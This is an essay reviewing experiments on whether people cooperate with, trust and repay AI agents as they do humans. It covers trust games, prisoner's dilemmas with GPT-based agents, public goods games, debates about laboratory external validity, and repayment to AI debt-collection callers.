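The two experiments differ most in how the second players behaved. In the British experiment, they returned 0.2 units less to ChatGPT than to a person, or about 0.14 standard deviations. In the American game, the gap was about one standard deviation. Dvorak and colleagues' index of reciprocity was also nearly the same for ChatGPT (0.62) and people (0.63). British participants were warier of the machine than the Americans, who trusted it but repaid it much less than they repaid a person.

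The most likely reason for the better repayment is that a person received ChatGPT's earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues found the same effect when they varied who got a machine's money. This does not explain the lower trust. First players were wary even when a random draw had put ChatGPT in charge, so they were not just reacting to someone's choice to hand a decision to a chatbot. An index of prosocial behaviour was 0.55 after a random takeover and 0.53 after deliberate delegation, a difference that was not significant.

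What participants read about the AI may matter more. The description that most Americans read in 2019 likened the AI to people, which encourages readers to expect human behavior. The British participants read about a real product and saw examples of its writing on unrelated subjects, which would not tell them whether they could trust it with money. Familiarity seems to have made little difference, since the nearly half of participants who had used ChatGPT before reacted to it no better than the rest. The wording cannot be the full explanation, because the Americans in 2020 who read nothing about how the AI reasoned still expected it to cooperate.

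The studies also took place in different countries and about four years apart, and no analysis of the existing data can separate the effects of those differences from the effects of the others. The effect of side-by-side choices is easier to test. In 2021, each participant faced either a person or an AI, so they never had to compare the two. An experimenter could give the British instructions to people who make only one choice each. If first players then trusted ChatGPT as much as a person, the comparison would have produced the mistrust.

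### Agents that talk before they choose

ChatGPT sent no messages in these games. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) let participants talk to their partners. They recruited 1,152 students at universities in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every time, so each round was a one-shot game. Before each choice, both players sent two free-form messages. The partners were either other students or agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

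Both players earned 70 points if they cooperated and 40 if they defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 80 and left the other with 10. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore means giving up 10 points to raise the partner's earnings by 60, while cooperating with a defector means giving up 30 to raise them by 40. Someone who values a stranger's points at 0.3 of their own should cooperate only with a partner who is likely to cooperate, so what the messages lead a player to expect matters a good deal.

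The agents came in three types that differed only in a paragraph of instructions. The cooperative agent was told to care about its partner's payoff as well as its own, the selfish agent only about its own, and the fair agent about both, with some priority to its own. None was told to cooperate or defect. The following figures come from the half of the experiment in which participants knew whether they faced humans or "intelligent machines".

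| Partner | Pairs agreed to cooperate | Participants then broke the agreement | Partner broke the agreement | Participants' cooperation compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 4 points lower (from 13 lower to 5 higher) |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | 17 points lower (8 to 26 lower) |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 27 points lower (17 to 36 lower) |

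Participants cooperated with fair agents almost as often as with one another, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. They cooperated much less with the cooperative agents, which never broke an agreement. Wang and colleagues conclude that only the fair agents overcame the machine penalty.

Participants still broke agreements more often with fair agents (57%) than with other students (45%), which the overall rates do not show. The fair agents mostly made up for this by reaching more agreements. Multiplying the agreement rate by the share of agreements kept gives the share of rounds in which participants made and kept an agreement: about 41% with another student, 38% with a fair agent, 26% with a cooperative agent and 17% with a selfish one.

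Wang and colleagues argue that the fair agent, which sometimes lets people down, does better than the one that never does because people respond to a partner who, like themselves, is willing to cooperate but ready to stop. Participants who met fair agents also gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated, and such estimates were the best predictor of a participant's own choices. A less flattering explanation is algorithm exploitation, in which students who met cooperative agents learned over ten rounds that these agents always kept their word, and stopped feeling any need to keep their own.

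Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve that shows participants cooperating most with agents that break a few promises. But the curve pools all three types of agent. Cooperative agents break no promises and most selfish agents break many, so the curve mostly reflects differences between the types and doesn't show that an agent would gain by occasionally breaking a promise.

A more serious problem is that the comparison that gives Wang, Song and colleagues' preprint *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) its title is also a comparison of two cities. According to the supplement, among the sessions with disclosed partners, those with fair agents were in Xi'an, while those with students, cooperative agents and selfish agents were all in Kunming. In one of the Xi'an sessions, participants' average age was 25 and 78% were women, whereas the Kunming sessions had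 average ages between 20 and 23 and were about half women.

The other half of the experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. There, participants knew only that they were playing "intelligent machines or humans". The human pairs and the fair agents were both in Xi'an, while the cooperative and selfish agents were in Taiyuan. Participants cooperated 2 points less with fair agents than with each other, and 6 points less with cooperative agents. The 4-point difference between the two types of agent was not significant. The result for fair agents therefore still holds when they and the human pairs are in the same city, and the 17-point gap for cooperative agents comes from a comparison within Kunming. But the fair and cooperative agents were in different cities in both halves, so it is uncertain how much of the difference between them comes from their instructions.

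### Playing the same AI again

Wang's participants could not expect to meet the same partner again. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 234 participants at two British universities. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. Each participant played seven games against either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or other participants. The AI began each game with no memory of the previous ones.

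In every round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. Repetition can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good, a strategy called grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points. Defecting from the start earns 37 once and then 17 in each of the four remaining rounds, or 105 points.

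Suppose a player believes that the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Playing grim trigger earns 150 against the first kind of partner and 0 + 4 × 17 = 68 against the second, while always defecting earns 105 and 85. Grim trigger is therefore better if 45p is greater than 17(1 − p), that is, if p is above 17/62, or about 0.27. Mutual defection also remains stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Whether players cooperate therefore depends a great deal on what they expect of each other, and talking can change those expectations.

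| Partner | Chat | Participants cooperated | Both players cooperated | University laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 49% | 45% | Birmingham |
| GPT-5.2 | once, before each game | 84% | 81% | Lancaster |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 85% | 83% | Lancaster |
| Another participant | before every round | 76% | 69% | Birmingham |

A single conversation raised cooperation with the AI by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of games in every condition and seldom defected first, so later conversations had few breakdowns in cooperation to repair. Anwar and Georgalos also cite a 2025 experiment by Niszczota and colleagues in which communication raised cooperation with language models in one-shot games.

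Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the participant was nearly always the first to defect. This looks like algorithm exploitation, but here it lost participants money. GPT-5.2 mostly played tit for tat, copying its partner's last move, and once a participant had defected, it often kept defecting until the end of the game. A participant who always defected against such a partner would earn 105 points instead of 150, a loss of £3.60 at the experiment's exchange rate if that game was the one that counted for payment. People who exploited the scripted AI in 2021 kept the extra money. The participants here may have expected to do the same, or they may have expected the AI to defect. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask them for predictions, so we cannot separate the two motives.

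With chat in every round, participants cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person. This difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. It is good evidence against a large machine penalty in this setting, but weak evidence that people prefer the AI. As the table shows, participants who talked to the AI were in Lancaster and those who talked to each other were in Birmingham. The chat window was also open for two minutes with the AI, to allow for the model's slow replies, but only 40 seconds with a person, and the typical message between people was two words long.

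The 35-point effect of chat also comes from comparing Lancaster with Birmingham, but the two student populations would have to differ enormously to produce a gap of that size. Location is harder to rule out as the cause of an 8-point gap.

Anwar and Georgalos did not run a condition in which two people played without talking, so they use a 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, whose payoffs and game lengths they had copied. Without chat, human pairs in that experiment cooperated 26% of the time, compared with 49% for participants who faced GPT-5.2. This gap does not show that people are readier to cooperate with a silent AI than with a silent person, because the computer in the earlier experiment misreported one action in ten and paid players according to the report. That noise makes cooperation riskier. By the calculation above, a player there would need to put the chance of meeting a cooperative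 partner at 0.40, instead of 0.27, for cooperating to be worthwhile, so one would expect less cooperation whoever the partner was.

The borrowed figures are more useful for comparing the effect of chat within each study. One conversation raised cooperation by 53 points between people and by 35 with the AI. Talking before every round added another 11 points between people and about 1 with the AI. Even this comparison is limited, because cooperation started lower in the noisy game and had further to rise. The comparison also doesn't show whether a machine penalty exists when nobody talks. Anwar and Georgalos's experiment doesn't measure the penalty before anyone speaks, so it cannot support their statement that the penalty "disappears" with communication.

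Participants may also have followed different strategies against the two kinds of partner. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which of six standard strategies best fitted the choices in each condition. With chat in every round, tit for tat fitted 40% of the people who faced a person and none of those who faced the AI. Of those who faced the AI, 40% seemed to cooperate unconditionally. But tit for tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same choices until somebody defects. Only 16% of rounds against the chatting AI came after a defection, so the estimates depend on few rounds.

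They also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only half the time. However, the great majority of the idle threats must have come from the AI. When chat was available in every round, 64% of GPT-5.2's contributions contained a threat, compared with 1.6% of participants' contributions, or about 14 in all, and the test of whether players carried out threats covers 108 cases. Nearly all the promises in the same analysis were also the AI's. People cooperated with the AI even though it threatened them often and did not always follow through.

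### Groups, rewards and punishments

In a group, players can influence one another directly or through the rest of the group. The standard experiment is the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, regardless of who contributed. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player. The contributor loses 0.6, the other three gain 1.2 between them, and the group gains 0.6. A selfish player contributes nothing, but if everyone does the same, everyone ends up with less than if they had all contributed.

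In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of this game in fixed groups of four. All the players were people, but some groups read that their three partners were machines. Some conditions let players pay after each round to reward others in their group, some to punish them, and some to do either.

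| What players could do between rounds | How much less they contributed with supposed machines (95% interval, tokens) |
|---|---|
| Nothing; saw only the total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Nothing; saw each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish | 2.3 less to 1.5 more |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions with both kinds of partner, so the gap between them stayed. The gap closed when players could use both rewards and punishments. Compared with having only one of the two, contributions with supposed machines rose by 1.8 tokens and contributions with people fell by 1 token, although that fall could be chance. If both estimates are right, roughly a third of the narrowing came from lower contributions with people. An organisation that wants as much cooperation as possible would judge this differently from one that wants machines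 and people treated alike.

Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When players could reward but not punish, those who had received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing whether they could earn the same rewards for less. They did not do this with people. The possibility of punishment seems to have stopped this behavior, even though players punished in only 2% to 4% of cases. The researchers had not predicted this result and looked for an explanation only after seeing the data, so the explanation needs a new experiment to confirm it.

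All four members of a "machine" group were people, so each was holding back from the other three. Players who saw a small pool had reason to contribute less, and the others mistook this response to their own low contributions for a machine's stinginess. The measured gap therefore describes groups of four people who each think the other three are machines. One person playing with three real machines that kept contributing might contribute more.

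In the simplest condition, participants who read that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as people in all-human groups. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found the same with a different design. Each group had three people and one scripted agent, labelled as either a human or an AI. The agent contributed everything, nothing, or the group's average from the round before. Players had 100 tokens in each of ten rounds and saw only the group's total.

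The researchers had predicted less cooperation in the groups with an "AI", but found no significant difference among the 236 participants in the final sample. They then ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect above a chosen size, and concluded that the label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens in either direction. The group's contributions in the previous round and the player's own earlier contributions predicted behaviour much better than the label did. The label also did not affect how participants played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma afterwards with a supposed member of their group.

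Mutzner and colleagues chose the limit of 5 tokens themselves and did not preregister the equivalence test. They treat the roughly 40 participants in each of the six versions of the experiment as independent observations, but each group included three participants, who reacted to the same totals. Each version had only about 13 separate groups, so the evidence is weaker than their count implies. About 19% of participants said they had doubted the description of their group, though excluding them did not change the findings.

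Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label mattered little because nobody could see which player had contributed what. That is plausible, but it does not explain the main result of Makovi and colleagues, a clear penalty even when players saw only the total. A simpler explanation fits both experiments. Holding back in a group with one machine still takes money from the people in it, but a player whose groupmates are all machines may believe that nobody loses. The same consideration separated the American trust game from the British one. A researcher could test this explanation by telling players in all-machine groups that each machine's earnings go to a person.

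None of these experiments fully restores reputation. Members of a fixed group can remember who contributed, and a partner in a repeated game remembers earlier rounds, but no participant had reason to fear that a later partner would hear how they had treated an AI. That fear does much to make people treat each other decently.

### What a live model costs in control

A scripted agent gives every participant in a condition the same partner, at least on average, whereas a language model has a different conversation with each participant and chooses its moves based on what that participant says and does. Anwar and Georgalos used one fixed version of GPT-5.2 with the same instructions throughout their experiment, but its estimated strategies still changed between conditions. Using the same estimation method for the model as for participants, they found tit for tat in 90% of its play without chat.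 When it talked once before each game, they found tit for tat in 47% of its play and grim trigger in 43%. They attribute the change to the participants, whose behaviour gave the model different situations to respond to. They are probably right, but if so, the conditions differed in more than whether people could talk.

Instructions alone do not determine how the partner behaves either. In simulations, Wang and colleagues gave the same "fair" instructions to four models from three companies. GPT-4 agents broke the fewest promises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents the most. The finding that fair agents draw as much cooperation as human partners do applies to GPT-4 with those instructions. A fair agent built on another model, or on a later version of the same one, could behave noticeably differently.

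Researchers can recover some control, but each method has a drawback. Recorded choices, which Dvorak and colleagues used, are the same for everyone but cannot respond. People posing as machines respond naturally, but only as people do. Wang and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the label from that of the model's behavior, because the same types of agent played both with and without disclosure. The gap between cooperative agents and human pairs in the same half of the experiment was 17 points when participants were told what they faced and 6 when they were not. For fair agents, it was 4 points and 2. These differences would directly estimate how much the label widens the gap if the sessions had not been in different cities. Participants who had not been told could also say afterwards, on average, whether their partners had been machines. Withholding the label therefore does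 not hide what a model is when it can talk freely.

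## Whether games predict conduct outside the laboratory

Everything described so far took place in experiments, and people may not treat an AI the same way on a road or over the telephone. That depends partly on whether games between people predict how they behave elsewhere, which economists have debated for decades.

A game might predict individual conduct, so that someone who keeps all the money in a trust game is also more likely than others to cut in front of a car. It might predict group averages, so that a city whose residents share more in the game also has more considerate drivers. Or it might predict the direction of an effect, so that a change that lowers cooperation in the game also lowers it outside. The machine penalty is an effect of this third kind, since researchers measure it by changing whether the counterpart is a human or a machine. A game could therefore correctly predict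 that drivers give way less to driverless cars, even if it can't identify which drivers are rude.

### Why a laboratory might mislead

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, describe the value of an action to a person as the sum of two parts:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

A person's choice can depend on both its effect on their wealth and its moral payoff. The moral payoff varies with the amount at stake, the strength of the social norm against the action, and how closely others are watching. Someone who keeps all the money in a trust game ends up richer but with a lower moral payoff. If the stakes are lower or the scrutiny is closer in the laboratory, the same person may share there and keep the money elsewhere.

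Participants know that a researcher is recording what they do. In one pair of dictator games, 22 of 48 people (46%) gave away at least $3 of their $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 12 of 77 (16%) did so when the experimenter could not find out who gave what. Levitt and List note that data from two other teams cast doubt on this result.

The best-known evidence that games can fail to predict conduct outside the laboratory comes from List's experiments with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers with similar offers to dealers at a card show, who did not know they were being studied. These dealers gave better cards for higher offers only when their reputation was at risk, that is, when the buyer could have the card graded and might come back.

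People probably mind being seen to cheat a person more than being seen to cheat a program. If so, scrutiny in the laboratory raises cooperation with people more than cooperation with machines, which enlarges the machine penalty. With nobody watching, American second players in the trust game might have shared much less often with people but hardly less often with the AI. Scrutiny may be stronger on a road than in an anonymous online game, however, because other drivers can see who cut in.

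Participants also bring their own context to a game. When researchers ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies, the results varied widely. The Orma of Kenya recognised the public goods game as similar to the *harambee*, a local collection for a school or road, and gave generously. Defection in a prisoner's dilemma also changes greatly depending on whether researchers call it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. Someone who plays with an AI may likewise think of a video game, where the computer is an opponent to beat.

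How people behave in a game also depends on the options it offers. When players in a dictator game can take money from the other person as well as give it, they give little. In another experiment, many people who would have shared money in a dictator game paid to avoid playing it. Someone who gets a call from an AI can hang up, an option not open to a participant who must choose one of two stars in a game with an AI.

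The evidence on the effects of stakes and of who takes part is weaker. Raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the sum, but raising it from $10 to $40 made no perceptible difference. Card dealers who declined to come to the laboratory were less generous to buyers at the show than those who came, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who played a dictator game during class gave more than students who had volunteered, the opposite of what we would expect if experiments attracted unusually generous people.

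### Camerer's reply

In a paper first circulated in 2011, the economist Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List that most experiments aim to find general principles about how incentives, rules and information affect behaviour, rather than to copy a particular market. Card shows are also unusual settings, and results from them need not hold elsewhere. Levitt and List accept this last point, and say that extrapolating from field data requires a theory just as much as extrapolating from a laboratory does.

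Camerer also pointed out that researchers can change most of the features Levitt and List criticize. They can raise the stakes, recruit professionals and describe a realistic situation. Only observation is hard to remove, because participants have to consent to the study. Where researchers had deliberately matched a laboratory experiment to a field setting, Camerer found that the results mostly agreed. He also re-examined the card-dealer data and considered the evidence for a difference between laboratory and field weaker than it had seemed.

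In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List responded that nobody can draw strong conclusions until researchers run more field experiments that connect the laboratory with the settings of interest.

The two sides are partly arguing about different predictions. Levitt and List mainly show that the amount of generosity in a laboratory is a poor guide to the amount elsewhere, while Camerer mainly defends experimental findings about how people respond when their situation changes. Both claims can be true, but neither is evidence that the people who are generous in a game are also the generous ones outside it. Researchers can learn whether they are only by observing the same people in both places.

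### The same people in a game and outside it

Levitt and List wrote that they knew of no evidence that people with strong social preferences in the laboratory behave similarly outside it, though they did not doubt that someone could collect such evidence. Dean Karlan had already published some in 2005. He ran a trust game and a public goods game with members of a group-lending programme in Peru, then checked whether they repaid their loans over the following year. Second players who had returned more money in the trust game were less likely to default. The amount that first players sent was not a good measure of trust, and Karlan suggested that it reflected a willingness to gamble.

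The game closely resembled the loan, since repaying a loan also means returning money that someone has entrusted to you. The result is encouraging for research on AI because the second player's role is also the one in which Americans most clearly exploited AI.

Edward Glaeser and colleagues had found a similar difference between the two roles in 2000, in experiments with Harvard students. Standard survey questions about trust, such as whether most people can be trusted, predicted how much students returned as second players much better than how much they sent as first players. Sending money was related to past trusting behaviour, such as lending possessions. Similarly, Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) found that questions describing a hypothetical version of a game predicted how students in Tehran played it, but general questions about their character did not, except for altruism. Asking people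 what they already let software do for them would probably reveal more about whether they would trust an AI with money than asking whether they trust AI.

These studies compared a small number of games with a small number of outcomes, so a chance correlation could easily be mistaken for a real one. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared many games with many outcomes. They recruited 363 people in London, mostly current and former students, for three sessions in one week. In the first session, participants reported how often they had done each of 20 kind acts, such as giving money to a charity. In the second, they played seven one-shot games, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. At the end of the third, they collected £30 in notes and coins and, as they left, encountered one of five situations that the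 researchers had staged.

| Situation outside the laboratory | Participants | Helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for help carrying boxes | 50 | 88% |
| A stranger asks to borrow a phone | 44 | 70% |
| A collector asks for money for a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| A collector asks for money for an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| A collector asks for money for the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

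Only one of the 48 correlations between choices in the games and conduct outside the laboratory was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The games explained less than 7% of the variation in past kindness in every analysis. The published version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez's *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), reaches the same conclusion. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, that version reports 40 correlations, of which one was significant before correction for the number of tests and none was significant after.

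The samples were too small to rule out a weak relationship. With about 50 people in a situation, a study has roughly a 16% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.14, and it would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance. But if every game had been related to every situation at that strength, several of the 48 tests would probably have detected it. Participants were also fairly consistent from one game to another, with correlations above 0.4 in some cases. So the games measured something stable about them, but it had little to do with how they behaved in the situations, such as whether they would lend a stranger a phone.

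Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between behavior in games and conduct outside the laboratory, and 0.27 in the papers that reported significant results, according to *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2020). If half of all people cooperate in a game and half do a certain good deed outside it, a correlation of r means that (1 + r)/2 of the cooperators do the good deed. At 0.14, 57% of cooperators and 43% of defectors do it. An employer or insurer who used the game to predict which individuals would do the good deed would be wrong about 43% of them, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

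### Noise in a single choice

A correlation can be weak even when the underlying relationship is strong, if each measurement is noisy. Suppose half the population does the kind thing 70% of the time, both in games and outside, and the other half does it 30% of the time in both. Each person's tendency to be kind is then the same in both settings. But a single act is a noisy measure of that tendency, so if a researcher records one choice in a game and one act outside for each person, the correlation is only 0.16.

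Averaging eight choices in the game raises the correlation with a single act to 0.31, because good and bad days partly cancel out. Averaging eight choices and eight acts raises it to 0.60. Nothing about the people has changed, only how well the researcher has measured them. The general rule is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the outside measure)

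where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people. In the example, the reliability of a single choice is 0.16 and that of eight choices together is 0.60.

Haesevoets and colleagues tested whether games predict conduct outside the laboratory in a study of 178 first-year psychology students in Belgium. The students played eight versions of the prisoner's dilemma, with different payoffs and partners, and answered questions about twelve kinds of considerate behaviour, including donating blood and environmental habits.

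| | Average correlation with one behaviour | Correlation with all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| One prisoner's dilemma choice | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Eight choices combined | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Combining choices helped less in a public goods game, where students behaved more consistently from one version to the next and a single choice was already a good measure. It also helped little in a game about sharing a common resource, where the correlation with the combined behaviours was only 0.12 after eight choices.

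The combined prisoner's dilemma score had a reliability of 0.80. Correcting for noise in the score gives a correlation of about 0.31 with the combined behaviours, and correcting for noise in the behaviours as well raises this only to about 0.34, so noise explains part of the weak correlation but not most of it. The behaviours were mostly self-reported, and students who like to appear considerate may do so both in a questionnaire and in a game, which could inflate the correlation.

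Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked participants' kind acts in daily life for 14 days and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. The games correlated weakly with single acts but predicted conduct much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds.

Measurement error can also make one trait look like two. *Experimenting with Measurement Error Techniques with Applications to the Caltech Cohort Study* warns that researchers who ignore it may mistake a known effect for a new one. For example, a researcher testing whether exploiting AI is a distinct tendency or merely general selfishness might control for selfishness with one choice in a dictator game. Because one choice measures selfishness poorly, much of it would remain uncontrolled and would look like a special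 attitude to machines. Most of the experiments with AI described earlier took only one choice from each person, which is enough to compare two groups but a poor basis for predicting which individuals will mistreat a machine.

### Making the game more like the situation

Combining choices measures a general tendency better, but a game may also predict conduct better if it resembles the situation of interest. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, recruited 440 people, mostly students, and had most of them play a dictator game. A few days later, as participants crossed a university square with €15 they had just received, an assistant asked them to give to a charity. The researchers made the game more like this request, one step at a time.

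| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with the donation in the square |
|---|---|
| Share €5 with another student | 0.21 |
| Share €5 with a charity | about 0.18 |
| Earn the €5 first, then share it with a charity | about 0.58 |
| Earn the money, then meet a collector with a bucket | 0.65 |

The largest improvement came when participants had to earn the money by typing sequences of letters and numbers. In the second version, where the researchers gave participants the money, people who gave nothing in the square had given an average of €1.96 to charity. This may matter for the AI experiments too, where a participant who takes everything takes points that neither player worked for.

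A correlation of 0.65 is very high for this kind of research. But the final version of the game differs from the request in the square in little more than the charity, the place and participants' knowledge that they were in an experiment, so the correlation mostly shows that people tend to give similar answers when asked nearly the same thing twice. The changes to the game did not improve its prediction of a different act of kindness, showing interest in volunteering after an email. A game that copies one situation may therefore predict conduct only in that situation. A realistic game about merging traffic would be a reasonable way to study automated cars but might be of little use for studying telephone agents.

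Researchers also need to say in advance what a game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that researchers can otherwise easily explain away a failed prediction by saying the game was never about that behaviour, or find an analogy for a successful one. Of the 52 papers they reviewed from leading economics journals, 34 named at least one setting outside the laboratory. Those settings fell into 22 categories, the most common being social and household interactions. For trust games, researchers also often mentioned labour relations and political issues.

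### Averages across 125 countries

Noise is much less of a problem for group averages, because it cancels out across people. The largest test so far, *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), added a game to the Gallup World Poll, a survey of representative national samples. It had 50,339 participants in 125 countries. Each person was matched with a stranger from the same country and could take either $100 or $70. If both took $70, a charity that fights global warming received $400. The researchers adjusted the sums to local prices.

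Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate in this game end up with less money than if neither had, and the benefit goes to others. Someone who expects the stranger to cooperate with probability p gives up $30 for the same probability of a $400 donation. That is worthwhile if they value each donated dollar at more than 7.5/p cents of their own money, or 15 cents if p is 0.5. The average cost of cooperating was under 3 cents, not $30, because the researchers planned to pay only one in ten participants in one of 114 countries. In the other 11 countries, the choice was hypothetical.

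Worldwide, 69% of people cooperated, with national rates from 28% in Egypt to about 92% in the most cooperative countries, including Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. With a typical sample of about 420 people per country, chance would produce only a quarter of the spread between countries, or about a sixteenth of the variance. The next table shows how national cooperation rates correlate with other national figures. All but the first correlation are calculated from the share of variance that Andre and colleagues report.

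| National figure | Correlation with cooperation in the game |
|---|---|
| GDP per person (logarithm) | 0.62 |
| Blood donations per person | 0.61 |
| Share with a COVID-19 booster | 0.51 |
| Share fully vaccinated against COVID-19 | 0.40 |
| Executives' ratings of cooperation between workers and employers | 0.18 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma run in 42 countries | 0.29 |
| Cooperation index from a meta-analysis of earlier games | −0.08 |

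The correlations with GDP, blood donation and vaccination are far higher than the 0.14 typical for individuals, and the one with GDP suggests that cooperation and wealth share about 38% of their variation. The link with GDP also held when the researchers compared regions within countries. But a national average can correlate with blood donation even if the game doesn't measure what makes people donate blood. Wealthy countries have more clinics and vaccines, and their citizens may find it easier to give up $30 and be more familiar with climate charities. Cooperation in the game was also more closely related to GDP than to cooperation in two other sets of games, which is hard to explain if the game measured little besides national cooperativeness. Andre and colleagues attribute the last result in the table to differences in procedure among the earlier experiments.

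The study therefore supports using games to compare large groups, provided that everyone plays the same game and the samples are representative. It gives much less support to comparisons of two groups. Karpus and colleagues' forecast about automated taxis rests on Japan and the United States alone, and a random guess would rank Tokyo and New York correctly half the time. The forecast also concerns the difference between how people treat humans and machines, which the 125-country study did not measure. In Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated less with people than Americans did, but they treated the AI no worse than a person.

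### The direction of an effect

Experiments may be better at predicting which way people will respond to a change than how many of them will behave well. Levitt and List's own evidence on scrutiny is an example. People gave less in the laboratory when they were anonymous, and something similar happened on a British fruit farm where, under the pay scheme, one worker's fast picking lowered the others' pay. Workers held back for their colleagues' sake only when colleagues could see them. Laboratory results would have been a poor guide to how considerate the pickers were, but they correctly indicated that people are more considerate when watched.

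In 2012 the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell made a broader comparison, of 217 pairs of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses in psychology. Large laboratory effects predicted field results more reliably than small ones did, and effects from social psychology were the most likely to reverse direction in the field. If that applies to economic games, the gap of about 41 points among American second players is a better guide to behavior outside the laboratory than the 13-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma. Both gaps, however, come from the kind of research in which reversals were most common.

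*Homo cooperans* (2026), published in *Science*, analyses data from 101,123 people in 125 countries and finds that they underestimate how willing others are to cooperate. Telling people the true figure raised cooperation, which fits the arithmetic above, since a higher p makes the donation worth more. The experiment did not address whether the same information would make people more likely to give blood or let another driver in, but researchers could test this outside the laboratory.

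Even if a game gets the direction of an effect right, the effect may not last. Levitt and List describe a field experiment in which workers who received an unexpected gift worked harder than others for the first few hours, but no harder over the following days. A one-hour laboratory session would have measured only the increase. The machine penalty could also fade as people get used to dealing with AI, or it could grow as they learn that machines don't retaliate. A one-shot game cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would need to follow the same people over weeks of ordinary contact with a person or an AI in the same job, for example borrowers who receive calls from human and AI debt collectors.

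## Conduct toward AI systems in use

A lender in China makes small loans to online shoppers, most of them under 30, and uses both people and AI to phone those who fall behind. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, used its records of more than 22 million late payments to find out whether borrowers repay as readily when an AI calls as when a person does.

### Debt collection by phone

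Repaying a loan resembles the second move in a trust game, and Karlan's Peruvian study linked the two. But a borrower who defaults faces late fees, a damaged credit record and possibly a lawsuit, while a participant who keeps everything faces no penalty. The caller also matters less than the other player in a game, because the company gets the money whether a person or an AI makes the call. One possible explanation of the American laboratory results is that nobody would receive the AI's earnings, but that cannot explain why borrowers repay less when an AI calls.

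Choi and colleagues used two designs. The first, a regression discontinuity design, relies on a company rule about people who have been late before. If they have 300 yuan (about $42) or less of the loan outstanding, AI callers keep the debt. If they have more, human callers take over by the sixth day at the latest. Someone who owes 299 yuan should be much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at the 300-yuan line probably comes from the difference in callers. The design understates the gap in repayment in the first days, because AI also handled about 80% of the debts just above the line on days 2 and 3, and about 60% on days 4 and 5.

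The second design is a randomized trial. Each month the company takes a random 10% of the larger debts and splits them in half. People call one half throughout, while AI calls the other half on days 2 to 5 and people take over on day 6. Choi and colleagues analysed borrowers who were late for the second time, because the borrowers who fall behind a third time might differ between the two groups.

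The researchers measured how much of the overdue payment borrowers had repaid by a given day, counting later repayments as worth slightly less. The table shows how much less borrowers repaid when AI made the calls, in percentage points of the overdue payment.

| Days past due | Small debts: AI throughout, compared with people from day 6 at the latest | Larger debts: AI on days 2 to 5 and then people, compared with people throughout |
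|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

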